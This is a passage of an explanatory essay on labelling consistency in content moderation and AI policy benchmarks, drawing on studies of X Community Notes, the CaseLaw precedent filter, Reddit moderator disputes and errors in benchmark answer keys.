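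X's rules for AI writers may widen the gap. A writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is its notes rated helpful minus those rated unhelpful, divided by all its notes that count, including undecided ones. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If a writer matched the rates in the table and none of its notes were rated unhelpful, it could submit 500 notes a day about scams but presumably fewer than 50 about immigration. AI writers therefore have a reason to avoid the subjects people disagree about most.

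The formula also measures disagreement on only one scale. Andreou and Sirivianos found that adding a second improved predictions of how people would rate notes. They interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left and right, X showed 71.5% of those that divided people least on the second scale, but 11.7% of those that divided them most. Adding the second scale wouldn't by itself get more of the most divisive notes shown, because their helpfulness scores stay low. X would have to decide whether a note needs agreement across one divide or both.

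Bridging protects against prejudices held by one side, but not against those both sides share. If left and right both underrate notes that defend an unpopular minority, the viewpoint terms can't explain the low ratings, so the formula scores the notes as less helpful.

Some notes fail only because too few people see them. X showed 7.8% of Greek-language notes, compared with 10.9% of notes overall, but the typical Greek note had only 19 ratings, compared with 37 overall. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language communities they examined, only Hindi remained below the overall rate.

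These gaps matter for training because most notes never get a verdict. Miller and colleagues report that among human-written notes that had at least ten ratings or already had a verdict, raters judged about 10% helpful and 9% unhelpful, and left about 80% undecided. A model trained to label a note unhelpful whenever X did not show it would learn that accurate notes about immigration are usually bad.

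### Deciding by past cases

Courts also try to be consistent by following precedent. In *Case as Judge* (2026), Lu, Li and colleagues describe a content filter for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu that decides new cases by comparing them with old ones. A model first extracts a post's main claim and the phrases most likely to break the policy. The system then finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of past decisions. Each one that is similar enough to the new post counts as one vote for its label, and the label with the most votes wins. If no past case is similar enough, a person decides.

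The researchers tested the system, called CaseLaw, on posts that stir up hostility between men and women. Expert moderators had sorted the posts into four levels of risk. A policy change then altered the labels of 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. CaseLaw's average recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8% after the change, while a conventionally trained model's fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. How strongly this result favours using precedent depends on whether the conventional model could also learn from the new labels.

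CaseLaw avoids retraining, but someone still has to revise the old decisions. About 8,000 of the library's 40,000 cases needed new labels, if the changes were spread evenly. The revision was easier because the moderators had separately recorded whether each post qualified for an exemption.

Precedent also makes a verdict easier to challenge, because a user can see which past cases decided it and argue that their own case is different. But the 16 votes are not independent. Lu and colleagues warn that a library full of nearly identical cases can multiply a labelling error. If one moderator mislabelled ten copies of a joke as high risk, those copies could outvote six correct decisions about similar jokes.

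### When moderators overrule each other

If reviewers disagree with each other, the precedents they set will be inconsistent. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million actions in five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities. In about one case in seven, one moderator removed a comment and another approved it.

Almost half of these disputes involved an automated moderator, and many were conflicts between a literal rule and a person's judgement. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter for transgender topics searched for the letters "tren". When a bot acted first in a dispute, it removed the comment 95% of the time. A model trained on the bots' decisions would learn to treat their mistakes as correct policy.

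Moderators also disagreed with one another, especially about trolling and harassment, where the verdict depends on what the writer meant. They seldom disagreed about formatting. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had on average 51 days more experience. Experience may improve judgement, or senior moderators may be more willing to overrule newer ones.

The researchers then asked six language models to predict the final decision from the comment and the community's rules. The best, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed human decisions and 0.51 on disputed ones. Guessing would score about 0.5, because the researchers had balanced approvals and removals. The models didn't see the surrounding conversation, and newer ones might do better. Still, a benchmark that leaves out disputed cases will overstate how well a model can stand in for a moderator.

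One in seven probably underestimates how often moderators would disagree. A disagreement appears in the logs only if a second moderator looks at the case and acts, and many "undisputed" decisions may never have had a second look. The communities had all chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political, so the rate elsewhere could be higher or lower.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

Replacing people with a program makes the answers consistent but not necessarily right. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public tests of whether models can apply written policies. In each, they looked for recorded answers that the policy didn't support and for scoring programs that misjudged a model's response.

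In one test, models calculate the tax someone owes. The form requires subtracting one line from another and entering zero if the result is negative. In one case the result was −1,090, and the program that produced the official answer kept the negative number. It therefore recorded a refund of $387 when the taxpayer owed $703. Rerunning the program would have reproduced its mistakes, but applying the rule correctly changed 27 of the 300 official answers and raised the scores of all three models tested.

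In another test, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. Fixing both faults raised the number of accepted answers from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91 and changed which model ranked first, though the models' responses stayed the same.

Other faults were less obvious. In a third test, one reference program counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer, so the errors cancelled out and the total was right. A fourth test, PolicyGuardBench, contained 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels. A model that always gives the same answer to the same input can't match all of those labels, however well it applies the policy.

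These faults are in breach labels, which should be the easy kind to check. A model trained on the uncorrected tax answers would lose reward for following the form. Xiao and Cai chose the tests deliberately and examined some only in part, so their findings don't show how common such errors are. They also used models to help interpret the policies and had no experts in the relevant fields.

### Collecting better verdicts

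Developers can avoid some of these problems by recording the exact question each reviewer answered and everything the reviewer saw. On Reddit, "approved" could mean that a comment broke no rule, that the breach was too minor to matter, or that a bot had made a mistake. A model trained only on that label can't distinguish these meanings. Separate fields for the rule, the penalty and the reason would let developers select the cases where reviewers answered the question the model will be given.

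Keeping every vote, rather than only an average, also makes it possible to change how votes are combined later. X could replace majority voting with bridging because it had stored who rated what. If it had kept only the percentage of helpful ratings, it couldn't have worked out which notes had support from both sides. Undecided cases need their own label for the same reason.

A model can learn directly from a divided vote. If 12 of 20 reviewers find a violation, the label is 0.6. Training with binary cross-entropy, the penalty Anthropic used for its output classifier, then pushes the model's estimate towards 0.6, whereas a majority label of 1 would push it towards certainty. The label doesn't show whether the reviewers disagreed about the facts, the rule or their values, so it helps to keep their reasons too.

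Careful verdicts take a lot of time, but a test set needs far fewer of them than a training set. If five reviewers each spent 20 minutes per case on 500 cases, the work would take about 830 hours in total. 500 cases are enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points. The reviewers should see the full record and decide separately before discussing a case, so that one confident person can't decide the verdict for everyone. They should also come from different groups, including the people the rule affects most.

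The cases should include a random sample of all decisions, not just the ones that somebody appealed or a second moderator happened to check. A separate set can concentrate on cases like the new shoes and the muddy feet, where following the rule's wording and following its purpose give different answers. If careful reviewers still split evenly on a case, the developer can check whether the model's estimate is close to 50%, instead of counting either answer as an error.
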